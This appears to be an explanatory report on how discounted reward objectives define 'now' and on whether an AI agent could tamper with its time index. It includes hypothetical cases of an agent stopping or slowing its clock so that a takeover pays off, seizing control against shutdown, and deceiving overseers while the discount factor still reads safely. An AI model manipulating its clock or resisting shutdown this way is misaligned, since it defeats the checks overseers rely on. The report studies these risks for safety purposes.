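# What "now" means in a time-discounted objective, and whether an agent can tamper with it

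## Discounted reward and the time it counts

Temporal discounting means giving a reward less weight the later it arrives. Economists use it to describe saving, biologists to describe when animals feed or breed, and computer scientists to train artificial agents. Every discounted objective depends on which moment counts as now and how much time lies between that moment and the reward, though its formula usually leaves this implicit. A person can settle both with a calendar, but an artificial agent that can act on the computer it runs on may be able to change them. No single literature covers the whole problem, but parts of it are covered in decision theory, in work on agents as parts of the physical world, and in proposals for AI systems that look only a short way ahead.

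Suppose a company lets an AI agent run its servers. The agent gives no weight to the company's interests, and with a year of quiet preparation it could make itself impossible for anyone to switch off. Discounting keeps it harmless. Its objective multiplies a reward's value by 0.9 for each day of delay, so a reward a year away counts for less than a quadrillionth of the same reward today, and a year of preparation can hardly be worthwhile. But the agent reads the number of days from the system clock of a machine it administers, and if that clock stops, next year's reward counts in full.

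Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, describes a similar case. If any AI takeover is at least six months away, a system that values only the reward within a shorter training episode has no incentive to join one. Carlsmith adds that the more comfort people take from such a limit, the more they need to ensure it holds.

### The discounted sum

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by trial and error, an agent acts in a series of steps. At each step it receives a reward, a single number that scores how things are going, and its goal is to collect as much reward as it can over time. With discounting, the quantity it maximises is the expected value of

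r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … = Σ γᵏrₖ

where rₖ is the reward k steps from now and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ once more. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give a worked figure: with γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 that lies ten steps ahead is worth 0.7 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.42. At a hundred steps it is worth just over 0.004.

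The choice of γ can decide which of two agents is better. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle, and another that explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 forever. After 100 cycles the first has about 90 and the second 36, but after 1,000 cycles the second is ahead. Discounting settles the comparison once γ is fixed. If the discount weights add up to 1, the first agent scores 0.9 for any γ, while the second scores about 0.21 at γ = 0.95 and about 0.94 at γ = 0.999.

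The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is a common summary of how far ahead an agent looks. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9, 20 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, explain it as proportional to the number of steps over which a reward loses half its value. Legg and Hutter make the stronger claim that an agent with γ = 0.95 will not plan further than about 20 cycles ahead. This is a rule of thumb, because a reward 20 steps away still keeps 36 per cent of its weight at that γ, and a large enough reward well past the horizon can still sway the agent's choice. Anyone who relies on the horizon as a safety limit therefore has to consider how large the rewards beyond it are.

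### Why objectives carry a discount

One reason to discount is that undiscounted totals can be infinite. If an agent might run for ever, earning 1 at every step gives an infinite total, and so does earning 1 at every second step, so the plain sum cannot rank the two. With γ below 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ). Legg and Hutter prefer instead to consider only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, which makes the discount factor unnecessary. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, call that approach elegant, but point out that an explicit discount lets whoever controls the agent directly adjust how short-sighted it is.

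Another reason to discount is impatience, which Paul Samuelson formalised in economics with his 1937 model of discounted utility. For an artificial agent, impatience mostly serves to discourage dawdling. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compares an agent that reaches a final reward of 1 in 15 steps with one that takes 17. At γ = 0.99, the rewards are worth 0.86 and 0.84. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, give a single rule for when to collect a reward that holds across biology, economics and machine learning. The agent should wait as long as the reward grows faster than the discount rate, and collect when the two rates are equal. At γ = 0.95, an agent will wait one more step only if the reward grows by at least 5.3 per cent.

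The discount can also stand for risk. A future reward may never arrive, because the agent or the reward may be gone by then, and Murphy reads 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step. Tannira and Bettencourt consider this risk the most important origin of discounting, ahead of intrinsic impatience and of changes in the standard by which people value rewards, such as inflation. But mortality alone predicts discount rates one to two orders of magnitude lower than researchers measure in humans and animals. Tannira and Bettencourt also observe that designers in reinforcement learning mostly pick γ for computational convenience.

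Whether γ stands for a risk or a preference affects whether an agent has reason to want an accurate clock, although this is an inference and these papers do not discuss it. If γ encodes a real chance of breakdown per day, an agent that counts too few days is mistaken about its odds of survival, which gives it an ordinary reason to want an accurate count. If γ is a bare preference, or a setting that someone chose for convenience, a wrong count conflicts with no outside fact except whatever the designers meant by a day.

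AI safety adds another reason. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) argues that an AI planning to seize its own reward channel would have to wait until it had a workable takeover plan, and deceive its overseers in the meantime. This requires patience, which γ controls. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) lists a limited planning horizon among its safety measures, but warns that a naive version might produce agents incapable of the long-term planning that many uses require. Later sections return to such short-sighted, or myopic, agents.

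Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, puts numbers on the link between patience and danger. In this model an agent earns a reward r at every step, and at every step its overseers may shut it down, with probability p. It can instead seize control at once. That costs it C along with one step's reward, always succeeds, and ends the risk of shutdown for good. The value of cooperating is r/(1 − γ(1 − p)), and the value of seizing control is γr/(1 − γ) − C. Take p = 0.01:

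| Discount factor γ | Value of cooperating | Value of seizing control | Seizing control pays if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 50r | 99r − C | C is below about 49r |
| 0.9 | about 9.2r | 9r − C | never |

At γ = 0.9 the agent cooperates even when the only penalty for takeover is the lost step. At this level of risk, the formulas show that it would switch to takeover at γ ≈ 0.91 if there were no further penalty. The model is very simple. It assumes that takeover cannot fail and that the chance of shutdown doesn't depend on what the agent does. Still, it gives formal support to the idea of trusting an agent purely because it cares little about the future, and it shows how heavily that trust would depend on the value of γ.

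### Origin and measure

That number means nothing until something fixes what it multiplies. An invoice payable within 30 days raises the same difficulty. The customer needs to know which date the 30 days run from, and also whether weekends count. A discounted objective needs both pieces of information too. Written out for an agent at time t, the sum is

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … = Σ γᵏrₜ₊ₖ

Here t is the origin, the moment that counts as zero, and k is the measure, the delay counted from t. Together they form the objective's time index.

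An error in the origin can matter a great deal or not at all, depending on the shape of the discount. If an objective gives full weight to rewards before 31 December and none to rewards after it, an agent that has the date wrong by a month will work for the wrong things. But with the geometric weights 1, γ, γ² and so on, moving the origin one step multiplies the weight of every future reward by the same number, and Lattimore and Hutter note that this rescaling leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. (This is also why a geometric discounter does not revise its plans merely because time has passed, as the next section discusses.) Textbooks differ on whether the next reward has weight 1 or γ, but the choice does not affect which plan ranks highest.

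The effect of a discount factor γ depends on how long each step lasts. Murphy calculates that if each step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of about two seconds. If each step lasts a day, the same γ gives a horizon of about 20 days. Because γ is a rate per step, any ambiguity about what counts as a step makes the discounting ambiguous too.

Saklakov's model can show how this affects safety, although Saklakov does not consider changing the measure of delay. If the delays of the cooperative agent with γ = 0.9 are counted by a clock that runs at a tenth of the proper speed, each step multiplies a reward's weight by 0.9 to the power of one tenth, or about 0.99. With that value in the two formulas, seizing control is better for the agent at any cost below about 45r. γ itself has not changed, so an engineer who inspected the agent's settings would still read 0.9.

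### The step counter in the standard model

This problem does not arise in most reinforcement learning work, because the field's basic model, the Markov decision process, fixes both parts of the time index in advance. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then returns a reward and a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, number the steps t = 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on.

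Under this numbering, delay is the number of exchanges between agent and environment. Chen and colleagues define the value of a state as the expected discounted sum over a run that starts in that state at time 0. They apply this definition to every state the agent might reach, so delay is always counted from zero at the agent's current state. The counter is a subscript in the notation that goes up by one with every exchange, so no action in the model can set it back, make it skip a number or hold it still.

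The model does not specify how steps relate to seconds. Sutton and Barto say that time steps "need not refer to fixed intervals of real time" and can be any successive stages of decision making. The turn-taking between agent and environment is also an idealisation. *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2019) replaces it with a framework in which states and actions evolve simultaneously, and finds that existing algorithms are suboptimal when they run in real time.

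Sutton and Barto generally count whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. They always place the computation of reward there, even when it happens inside a robot's or an animal's body, because it defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". One could argue the same for the step counter, since it also helps to define the task, but Sutton and Barto have no reason to. Their model treats reward as a signal from the environment, so a designer has to build something that produces it. Because the counter appears only as notation, it is easy to build an agent without asking what physical thing does the counting.

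### Agents inside their environment

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters to describe what an agent loses when it is part of the world it acts on. Alexei plays a video game. He sees it only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can treat himself as an unchanging atom because he does not exist in the world he is trying to optimise. Emmy lives inside her world, so her decisions are events in it and she is made of the same stuff as everything else.

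Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a good theoretical model of agents like Alexei. It is an idealised, uncomputable agent that weighs every computable environment it might be in. At step k, AIXI picks the action that maximises its expected total reward from step k to a final step m. The formula takes k and m as given, so AIXI does not have to find out what k is and cannot change it by acting on the environment. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic, because agent and environment are separate and interact only through fixed channels.

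Demski and Garrabrant describe an embedded agent as one that lacks well-defined channels for input and output, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of parts similar to those of the environment. They draw conclusions from this about choice, self-knowledge and the delegation of goals. The conclusion about time is a further inference, but a short one. Without well-defined channels, nothing in the world marks where one exchange between agent and environment ends and the next begins, so there is no ready-made count of exchanges. They also note that a world much larger than the agent may contain other copies of it. Each copy could keep its own count. An agent made of ordinary physical parts also has to use some of those parts to keep time.

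A deployed AI system already looks more like Emmy than like Alexei in this respect. Its step count is a value in memory, and restarting from a backup can return it to an earlier value. The system measures seconds with an oscillator on a circuit board and usually gets the date over a network from a server that someone else runs. With enough access to its own machine, it can overwrite the step count, change how software reads the oscillator, and get the date from a different server.

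## Preferences anchored to a date and preferences anchored to the present

An agent can know the date of every event it cares about and still not know when to act. Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, gives the example of a professor who wants to be on time for a department meeting and correctly believes that it starts at noon. At noon he is sitting motionless in his office, then suddenly gets up and leaves. He leaves because he has come to believe that the meeting starts now. His belief that it starts at noon can't explain why he gets up, because he has held it all along.

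"Now" is an indexical, a word like "I" or "here" whose reference depends on who uses it and when. Perry calls such words essential because replacing them with another term for the same thing can stop an explanation of someone's action from working. If a professor says he left because the meeting starts at noon, his listeners assume he also believed it was noon. If he had thought it was 5 p.m., his belief that the meeting starts at noon would not explain why he left.

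One could treat "My meeting starts now" as a claim that is true at some times and false at others. Perry replies with a second version of the story, in which the professor has written that sentence on the board and has believed for hours that it is true at noon. At noon, he therefore believes something that is true at noon, but he still has no reason to move. Perry concludes that what people believe is different from the state they are in when they believe it. The professor believes the same thing about noon before, during and after the start of the meeting. But he goes from a state he would express as "it will begin" to "it is beginning" and then "it has begun", and these lead him to prepare, to move and to apologise. Such states can be out of date. Rip Van Winkle wakes up in the states he fell asleep in twenty years earlier, and most of the beliefs they give him are now false. A computer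 system restored from an old backup could be in the same position.

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, extends the point from belief to desire. Lewis knows that he will finish the year's graduate admissions next Wednesday evening, and that he will then sit by the fire and think "Thank goodness that's over". He wants to be located after the chore. Its dates can't be what will please him, since he knew them while he was still miserable. Lewis thinks decision theory can handle such desires with very little change. It normally assigns probabilities and utilities to possible worlds, which are complete histories, but it can assign them instead to centred worlds, which are complete histories with one position marked as the agent's own. An objective that discounts from the present needs centred worlds, because the value it gives a history depends on which position is marked.

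Some philosophers deny that indexicals are essential to action. Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, defend the case they made in their 2013 book *The Inessential Indexical*. In one example, François believes that François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes that François will be safe if he ducks under the table, so he ducks. Cappelen and Dever hold that this can be a complete explanation of his action, although it attributes no "I" thoughts to him. As a proof of concept, they describe an agent that forms many third-person intentions, constantly compares them with the actions it can perform, and acts when it finds a match. They also imagine a helpful god who sends François under the table as soon as he has the right third-person beliefs. According to a review of *The Inessential Indexical* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews,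 the book takes Perry's stories to show only that non-indexical terms cannot always replace indexical ones in explanations of action.

Most of this debate is about "I". Morgan, in *Temporal indexicals are essential*, grants that the sceptics may be right about "I" but argues that they are wrong about "now". A person might have a private inner name that always refers to her and directly triggers her movements, and so could act without indexical thoughts. No inner name could do the same for "now". A mental item that refers to 3 p.m. when she thinks it at 3 p.m. and to 8 p.m. when she thinks it at 8 p.m. is an indexical. If she instead has a new item for each moment, she has never used it before and can't have a settled disposition to act on it. Nor can she rely on unconscious skill. Her body can learn to close doors because the same movements work each time, but it can't learn to act at 3 p.m.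 on 24 August 2017 in this way because that moment comes only once.

Morgan's argument is convincing for an agent that does its own timekeeping. Cappelen and Dever's god could still move the professor at noon, but the god would then have to know when it was noon. A computer's scheduler, which starts other programs at set times, plays a similar role. A backup job can run at 03:00 without any belief about the present because the scheduler compares the clock with its list. So whichever side is right about belief, some physical process has to pick out the present, either inside the agent or outside it. This is an inference, since neither side is concerned with how machines keep time.

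### Fixed dates and a moving present

A discounted objective can weight rewards by their date or by their distance from the present. Under a fixed-date objective, the weight on each date stays the same as time passes. Under a moving-present objective, it changes, because it depends on how far the date is from the moment of choice. Lattimore and Hutter describe a simple example of each. A fixed-lifetime agent gives full weight to every reward before a certain step and none to later ones, while a constant-horizon agent gives full weight to rewards within a set number of steps from its current one. On the first day of a 30-day month, an agent that cares about that month and an agent that cares about the next 30 days have the same preferences. On the 29th, the first agent has two days left to care about, and the second still has 30.

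With exponential weights, the difference usually disappears. Suppose the agent is choosing at date s, and let rₜ be the reward on date t. The two objectives are

Fixed-date: F = Σ γᵗrₜ, summed over all dates t

Moving-present: Mₛ = Σ γᵗ⁻ˢrₜ, summed over dates t from s onwards

Because γᵗ = γˢ · γᵗ⁻ˢ, the factor γˢ can come out of every term from date s onwards:

F = (weighted rewards before s) + γˢ · Mₛ

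If the agent can't change the past, the rewards before s are the same for every plan it could now choose. If it knows the date, γˢ is a single positive number that multiplies the value of every plan. F and Mₛ therefore rank all plans alike. For instance, suppose γ is 0.9 per day and today is day 10. A reward of 100 on day 12 and a reward of 110 on day 13 are worth 81 and 80.2 counted from today, or 28.2 and 28.0 counted from day 0, so the reward of 100 is worth more in both cases, and by the same ratio.

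This explains why most work on reinforcement learning can ignore the distinction. But the derivation relies on a known date, an unchangeable past and a single moment of choice. If any of these is missing, the two objectives can rank choices differently, even with exponential weights. The examples below are inferences from the algebra.

**Unknown date.** Suppose an agent with a daily discount factor of 0.9 thinks today is equally likely to be day 0 or day 10. It is offered a bet that gives a reward of 1 tomorrow if today is day 0 and a reward of −2 tomorrow if today is day 10. If the agent discounts from the present, both outcomes are one day away, so the bet is worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2) = −0.45 and the agent refuses it. If it discounts from day 0, the possible loss falls on day 11 and shrinks to less than a third of its size, so the bet is worth 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 2 × 0.9¹¹, or about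 +0.14, and the agent accepts it. Spohn (2024) makes the underlying point in *Indexical utility*: getting $100 today and getting $100 on 1 November have the same utility only for someone who is sure that today is 1 November.

The fixed-date sum includes rewards before s and gives them more weight than any later reward of the same size, so an agent that could change them would have a strong incentive to do so. A later section discusses this incentive. The moving-present sum starts at s and excludes earlier rewards. Lattimore and Hutter can ignore the weights on past steps because their formula for a plan's expected rewards sets all past rewards to zero.

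Suppose two copies of a program start running, one on day 0 and one on day 10, and whatever the program chooses takes effect in both. It can choose a reward of 1 for the day-0 copy or a reward of 2 for the day-10 copy, each arriving one day after that copy starts. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, these rewards are worth 0.9 and 0.63 counted from day 0, but 0.9 and 1.8 counted from each copy's own start. The copies share the choice but have different presents, and the moving-present formula does not specify which present to count from.

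The closest example in Lewis is about place. An amnesiac called Lingens works out that he is lost in either Stanford's library, where the way out is down, or Widener Library, where it is up. He knows from his reading that there is a lost amnesiac in each. Even if he knew the complete history of the world, he would not know which of them he is or which way to go.

### Stationarity, invariance and consistency

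Exponential weights are special because only they let the two kinds of objective agree at every date. Economists arrived at this result through three conditions on preferences, which are easy to confuse. Suppose someone faces three choices between $100 and $110, where the larger sum always comes a day later:

| Choice | When the person judges it | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Today | $100 today or $110 tomorrow |
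| Far | Today | $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days |
| Revisited | 30 days from now | $100 that day or $110 the day after |

Stationarity requires the same answer in Near and Far. Time consistency requires the same answer in Far and Revisited, which offer the same sums on the same dates. Time invariance requires the same answer in Near and Revisited, which look identical to the person choosing but happen a month apart.

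More generally, let (x, a) ≽ₛ (y, b) mean that, judging at moment s, the agent likes x on date a at least as much as y on date b. For any shift in time h, with no date earlier than the moment of judgement, the conditions are

- Stationarity: (x, a) ≽ₛ (y, b) if and only if (x, a + h) ≽ₛ (y, b + h)
- Time consistency: (x, a + h) ≽ₛ (y, b + h) if and only if (x, a + h) ≽ₛ₊ₕ (y, b + h)
- Time invariance: (x, a) ≽ₛ (y, b) if and only if (x, a + h) ≽ₛ₊ₕ (y, b + h)

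Any two of these conditions imply the third, as Yoram Halevy pointed out in 2015. Each condition requires a different pair of the three listed comparisons to agree. If Near agrees with Far and Far agrees with Revisited, then Near agrees with Revisited, and the same reasoning works for any other two conditions.

Fixed-date objectives are always time-consistent, because their weights don't move, and moving-present objectives are time-invariant as long as the discount function stays the same, because they depend only on delays. Preferences with both properties must be stationary, which for a discounted sum means exponential weights. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* makes a similar argument in philosophical terms. It reads time consistency as the principle that it shouldn't matter whether something is past, present or future, and time invariance as the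 principle that calendar position shouldn't matter. Together, the two principles require exponential discounting but don't limit how steep it is.

In 1955 Robert Strotz proved that, if the discount depends only on delay, people who keep re-evaluating their plans will stick to them only if they discount exponentially. In 1960 Tjalling Koopmans derived exponential discounting from a set of axioms that included stationarity, which he explained as the idea that the passage of time has no effect on preferences. *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* (Callender 2021) objects to readings of this kind. Stationarity compares two preferences that someone holds at the same moment, so a person who violates it hasn't yet changed their mind. To conclude that they will, one has to assume time invariance as well.

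People often violate that assumption. Most discounting experiments question subjects on a single occasion, so they test only stationarity. According to Spohn, Halevy's experiments tested all three conditions and found that only 45 to 60 per cent of subjects had time-invariant preferences. About 80 per cent of those were also stationary, and so consistent. Callender describes a 2017 study in rural Nigeria in which 43.4 per cent of subjects violated consistency, but only about half of these also violated stationarity. Subjects who were inconsistent but stationary tended to be short of cash, and someone whose income has unexpectedly dropped may have a good reason to change plans. So a preference reversal doesn't by itself show that someone was discounting from a moving present.

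### A hyperbolic reversal

For an agent that does discount from a moving present, any weights other than exponential ones can produce a reversal. Economists often describe human impatience with hyperbolic weights, 1/(1 + κk), where k is the delay and κ sets how steeply the weights fall. They drop quickly at first and then level off. Take κ = 0.2 per day and the same choice between $100 on day 30 and $110 on day 31. The agent values them as follows:

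| Day of judgement | Value of $100 on day 30 | Value of $110 on day 31 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.29 | 15.28 | $110 |
| 20 | 33.33 | 34.38 | $110 |
| 25 | 50.00 | 50.00 | Neither |
| 29 | 83.33 | 78.57 | $100 |
| 30 | 100.00 | 91.67 | $100 |

For almost four weeks, the agent plans to wait for the larger sum, and then it takes the smaller one. An exponential agent might prefer either sum, but would not switch. At γ = 0.95, it values the larger sum 4.5 per cent more than the smaller one, however far away they are.

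A trader could profit from the switch. Suppose the hyperbolic agent holds a ticket for the $100. On day 0 it would pay 50 cents to swap this for a ticket for the $110, because it values the swap at about 99 cents. On day 30 it would pay $5 to swap back, because by then it values the $100 at $8.33 more than the $110. The agent would then have its original ticket and $5.50 less.

The reversal depends on both the shape of the weights and the fact that the steep part of the curve moves with the agent. If the agent kept its day-0 weights and tied them to calendar dates, it would still value the two sums at 14.29 and 15.28 on day 30, and would wait for the $110. A hyperbolic fixed-date objective is therefore consistent over time.

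Philosophers disagree about whether such reversals are irrational. Callender thinks that non-exponential discounting is often rational, and points out that the only sure virtue of exponential discounters is that they stick to their plans, even if those plans ruin them. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* is more favourable to the exponential standard but questions the argument from exploitation. Someone who discounts at 5 per cent at every step except one, where the rate is 4.99 per cent, can be exploited in principle, but in practice a trader would have to be ready to act on a difference of a hundredth of a percentage point. Consistency still matters to an agent's designer, even if rationality does not require it, because an inconsistent agent may not carry out the plan that the designer inspected.

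### Discounts that change with age

Lattimore and Hutter allow the agent's whole set of weights to change as it gets older. People, for example, tend to become less short-sighted with age. At step k, the agent gives weight dₖ(t) to a reward at step t, and the sets of weights d₁, d₂, and so on need not be related. Lattimore and Hutter call the agent time-consistent if, in every possible environment, the plan that is best by its earlier weights is still best by its later ones.

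They prove that this holds exactly when, for every step k, there is a number αₖ such that

dₖ(t) = αₖ · d₁(t) for all t ≥ k

An agent is consistent only if, at each step, its weights on the remaining future are its original weights, all multiplied by the same number. Any such agent is consistent because rescaling doesn't change the ranking of plans. To show that no other agent is, we can choose a reward at step t₁ and another at step t₂ so that the agent is indifferent between them under its original weights. If it is consistent, it must still be indifferent at step k, so the ratio between the two weights must be unchanged. Since this applies to every pair of future steps, all the weights must have changed by the same factor.

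Strotz's result follows in a few lines. In a moving-present objective the weights move with the agent, so d₂(t + 1) = d₁(t). Consistency requires d₂(t + 1) = α₂ · d₁(t + 1). Together these give d₁(t + 1) = d₁(t)/α₂, so each weight is the same fraction of the one before it, which is exponential discounting with γ = 1/α₂. The theorem also covers agents that Strotz's result does not. Any set of weights is consistent if the agent keeps it attached to the same dates, and Lattimore and Hutter note that, apart from rescaling, this is the only way to be consistent. Every consistent discounter therefore behaves as if it had a fixed-date objective, even if its formula starts from the present.

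The constant-horizon agent fails the condition, and Lattimore and Hutter show that it can end up never collecting a reward. For example, a one-off reward might grow while the agent waits, from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on. An agent that cares only about the current step and the next one prefers to wait one step for 2/3. At the next step it prefers to wait for 3/4, and it keeps waiting for ever. An exponential agent with γ = 0.95 waits three steps and takes 4/5, because one more step would increase the reward by only 4.2 per cent, less than the 5.3 per cent it needs to keep waiting.

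An agent that cares only about the current step fails the condition too. At step 1 it gives step 2 a weight of zero, and at step 2 it gives that step full weight, which is not a multiple of zero. It makes no plans that it could later break, but at each step it would sacrifice everything its later self cares about for a trivial gain. This follows from the theorem, though Lattimore and Hutter don't discuss the case. It is relevant to later sections because some of the myopic agents there look only one step ahead.

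Small departures from the condition do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter prove a limit on how much an agent loses, as measured by its original weights, when it acts on its changing weights instead. The limit depends on the total change in the weights from one step to the next. Rounding errors in an exponential discount, for instance, can't seriously affect what the agent does. For larger departures, Lattimore and Hutter note that an agent that foresees its change of mind may give up some reward to commit itself in advance. A later section considers what such an agent might do to its successors.

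The theorem also applies to an agent with a faulty clock, although Lattimore and Hutter do not discuss clocks. Suppose an agent discounts by 0.9 per day and its clock unexpectedly slows to a tenth of its proper speed. As in the earlier example, the effective daily factor becomes about 0.99. The new weights are not a multiple of the old ones, so the agent may abandon its earlier plans. If the agent had known from the start that the clock would slow down, and its objective were defined by clock readings, it would have planned for the slow readings and would have nothing to revise. It would be consistent, but it would still give a distant reward far more weight than its designers intended.

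The theorem also assumes that the agent's actions don't affect the weights. The weight dₖ(t) depends only on the step numbers k and t, which no action can change. If the weights depend on a clock that the agent can reset, different plans can lead to different weights, and the condition no longer guarantees anything about which plan the agent will choose.

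## What "now" refers to for an agent that is part of its world

A moving-present objective needs a value for s, the date of the choice, which the formulas so far have taken as given. A physical agent has to obtain this value, and the laws of physics don't supply it. *The Physics of 'Now'* (Hartle, 2005) points out that these laws describe a four-dimensional world with no unique division into space and time, so no moment is present for the whole universe. Hartle concludes that past, present and future are features of particular systems that gather and use information, such as people and robots, and that they depend on how those systems work.

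### The newest input

Hartle imagines a robot that stores pictures of its surroundings in a row of memory registers, P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on. At regular intervals it erases the oldest picture, moves the others one register along, and stores a new one in P₀. A background process uses the pictures to update a simplified model of the world, which might include the positions of food and predators. A second process makes decisions, and its only direct inputs are this model and the newest picture. Hartle identifies the robot's present with the contents of P₀ and its past with the contents of the other registers.

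On this account, every instant of the robot's life has its own present, which is the newest picture at that instant, so the present is not a point that moves along that life. Each present lasts for some time, because P₀ doesn't change until the next picture arrives. Hartle puts the comparable interval for humans at about a tenth of a second.

P₀ works like the word "now". The decision process always reads the same register, but the contents depend on when it reads them, and it doesn't need the date. Hartle does not discuss objectives, but a robot of this kind could discount from the present by measuring every delay from the picture in P₀.

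Other designs are physically possible, and Hartle describes three. A Split Screen robot makes decisions directly from two registers, the newest and one from a fixed time earlier, so its present consists of two times at once. An Always Behind robot uses only an older register and the background model, so its answers about what is happening now would be out of date. A No Schema robot has no background model and uses all its registers equally, so it recalls everything in its records as vividly as the present. Hartle expects evolution to favour the ordinary design, because the most recent information is usually the most useful. To catch a fly, for example, a frog needs to know where the fly is now, not where it was ten seconds ago.

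Whether such a lag affects a discounted objective depends on the weights. Suppose an Always Behind robot uses a picture of the world that is ten seconds old, and gives full weight to rewards within 60 seconds of its present and none to later ones. If it counts from the time of that picture, it ignores everything more than 50 seconds after it decides. With exponential weights, as before, shifting the starting point doesn't change how plans rank. A Split Screen robot with a 60-second limit would also need a rule for which of its two presents to count from.

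Rewiring the registers changes which moment the robot treats as present, but it can't easily change which direction is the past. Hartle's robot erases a picture at every step, and erasing a record increases entropy, so the robot has to form memories in the direction of time in which entropy increases. To build a robot that remembered the future, an engineer would have to reverse the robot's surroundings as well. Doing this for a single day would mean dealing with every molecule and photon within 20 billion kilometres.

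### The length of a history

For AIXI, the idealised agent described earlier, only the length of its history determines the current step. The history is the complete sequence of the agent's actions and percepts so far, where a percept is an observation together with a reward. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives a compact version of the standard definition. At step t, the agent has a history of t − 1 actions and percepts, and it chooses the action with the highest expected discounted reward from step t onwards, given that history. An agent whose history contains 400 exchanges is therefore at step 401. The paper also proposes its own agent, whose pseudocode sets t to 1 before the first action and adds 1 at the end of each pass through the main loop. Nothing the agent does in its environment can change how t is set or incremented.

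Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study joint AIXI, a variant of AIXI that uses a single probability distribution to predict both its actions and its percepts, as though the same laws produced both. The agent's behaviour becomes part of the world it models, but its present is still the end of the sequence of actions and percepts so far.

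A real agent has to store that list somewhere. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) observe that models like AIXI assume a perfect memory of the whole history, but a real agent's memory is part of the environment, which can alter it. They show that this can change which behaviour is optimal. In some environments, for example, only truly random behaviour is optimal. We can infer that altering the memory can also change the time index. If an agent gets its index by counting the entries in its memory and someone deletes the last 100 exchanges, the index goes back 100 steps.

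### An agent that the environment computes

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes the separate agent altogether, in three stages. At first, the agent chooses its next program as well as its next action. Then the environment gets the power to rewrite that program before it runs. Finally, the environment does the running too. The agent is now just a region of the world, like a pattern of cells on a grid, and the world's own dynamics turn its state at one step, πₜ, into its state at the next, πₜ₊₁. The value of such an agent is

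V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

where the sum runs over every possible state πₜ. Here ρ is the probability that the environment produces that state after the earlier ones, u is a utility between 0 and 1, and γₜ is the weight on step t. The last term repeats the calculation from the new state onwards. The weights add up to 1, so the total is an average of the utility at every step, weighted by γₜ. The best agent is the initial program π₁, up to some maximum length, that gives the highest value.

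Orseau and Ring illustrate this with an agent in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Part of the agent is a pattern called its heart, and the utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Patterns that move in from elsewhere on the grid can destroy the heart, so a good initial program learns to avoid them.

In this report's terms, V is a fixed-date objective whose origin is the agent's launch. The weight γ₅₀ applies to step 50 however old the agent is, and the formula never restarts from a later present. Orseau and Ring remark that only whoever writes π₁, such as the programmers, makes a genuine choice. They also note that the best agent need not represent u or the weights. It could therefore score well without any notion of "now".

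The time index looks secure here because the notation fixes it, as it did in the standard model. The t in πₜ numbers the environment's steps, and neither the agent nor ρ produces that number. Even if the agent destroyed every clock on the grid, γ₅₀ would still apply to step 50. But an engineer who wanted a machine to pursue V deliberately would have to give it some physical way to estimate t, which the formula does not describe.

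Wyeth and Hutter say that this model seems to capture all the problems of being embedded, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, consider it a better fit for the real world than the traditional framework, but find a problem with agents that treat their future versions as ordinary parts of the environment. In one model based on formal logic, such an agent can put off an important task for ever, because each version concludes that a later one will do it. The constant-horizon agent in the previous section also waited for ever, but because its weights kept moving. Here the cause is faulty reasoning about successors, which would remain even if every version agreed on the date and the weights.

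### Finding the agent in a model of the world

A description of the world as a sequence of states has no viewpoint, so an agent that uses one needs a further rule to identify which part of the description represents the agent now. In *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, Bensinger calls such rules bridge hypotheses. They connect an agent's observations to the things in its world model, including its own hardware.

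Bensinger's example is an agent called Cai that receives a sequence of colours and tries to predict the next ones. Cai believes it is the central tile in a three-by-three grid of white, grey and black tiles. It guesses that each group of four colours shows its four neighbours in turn, with cyan for black, yellow for white and magenta for grey. To fit the data, this hypothesis needs complicated laws for how the tiles change. A second hypothesis adds an exception to the colour rule, that a grey tile to the north looks black. With that exception, the laws are simple. Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, and nothing else changes. Both hypotheses fit every colour so far but predict different future colours.

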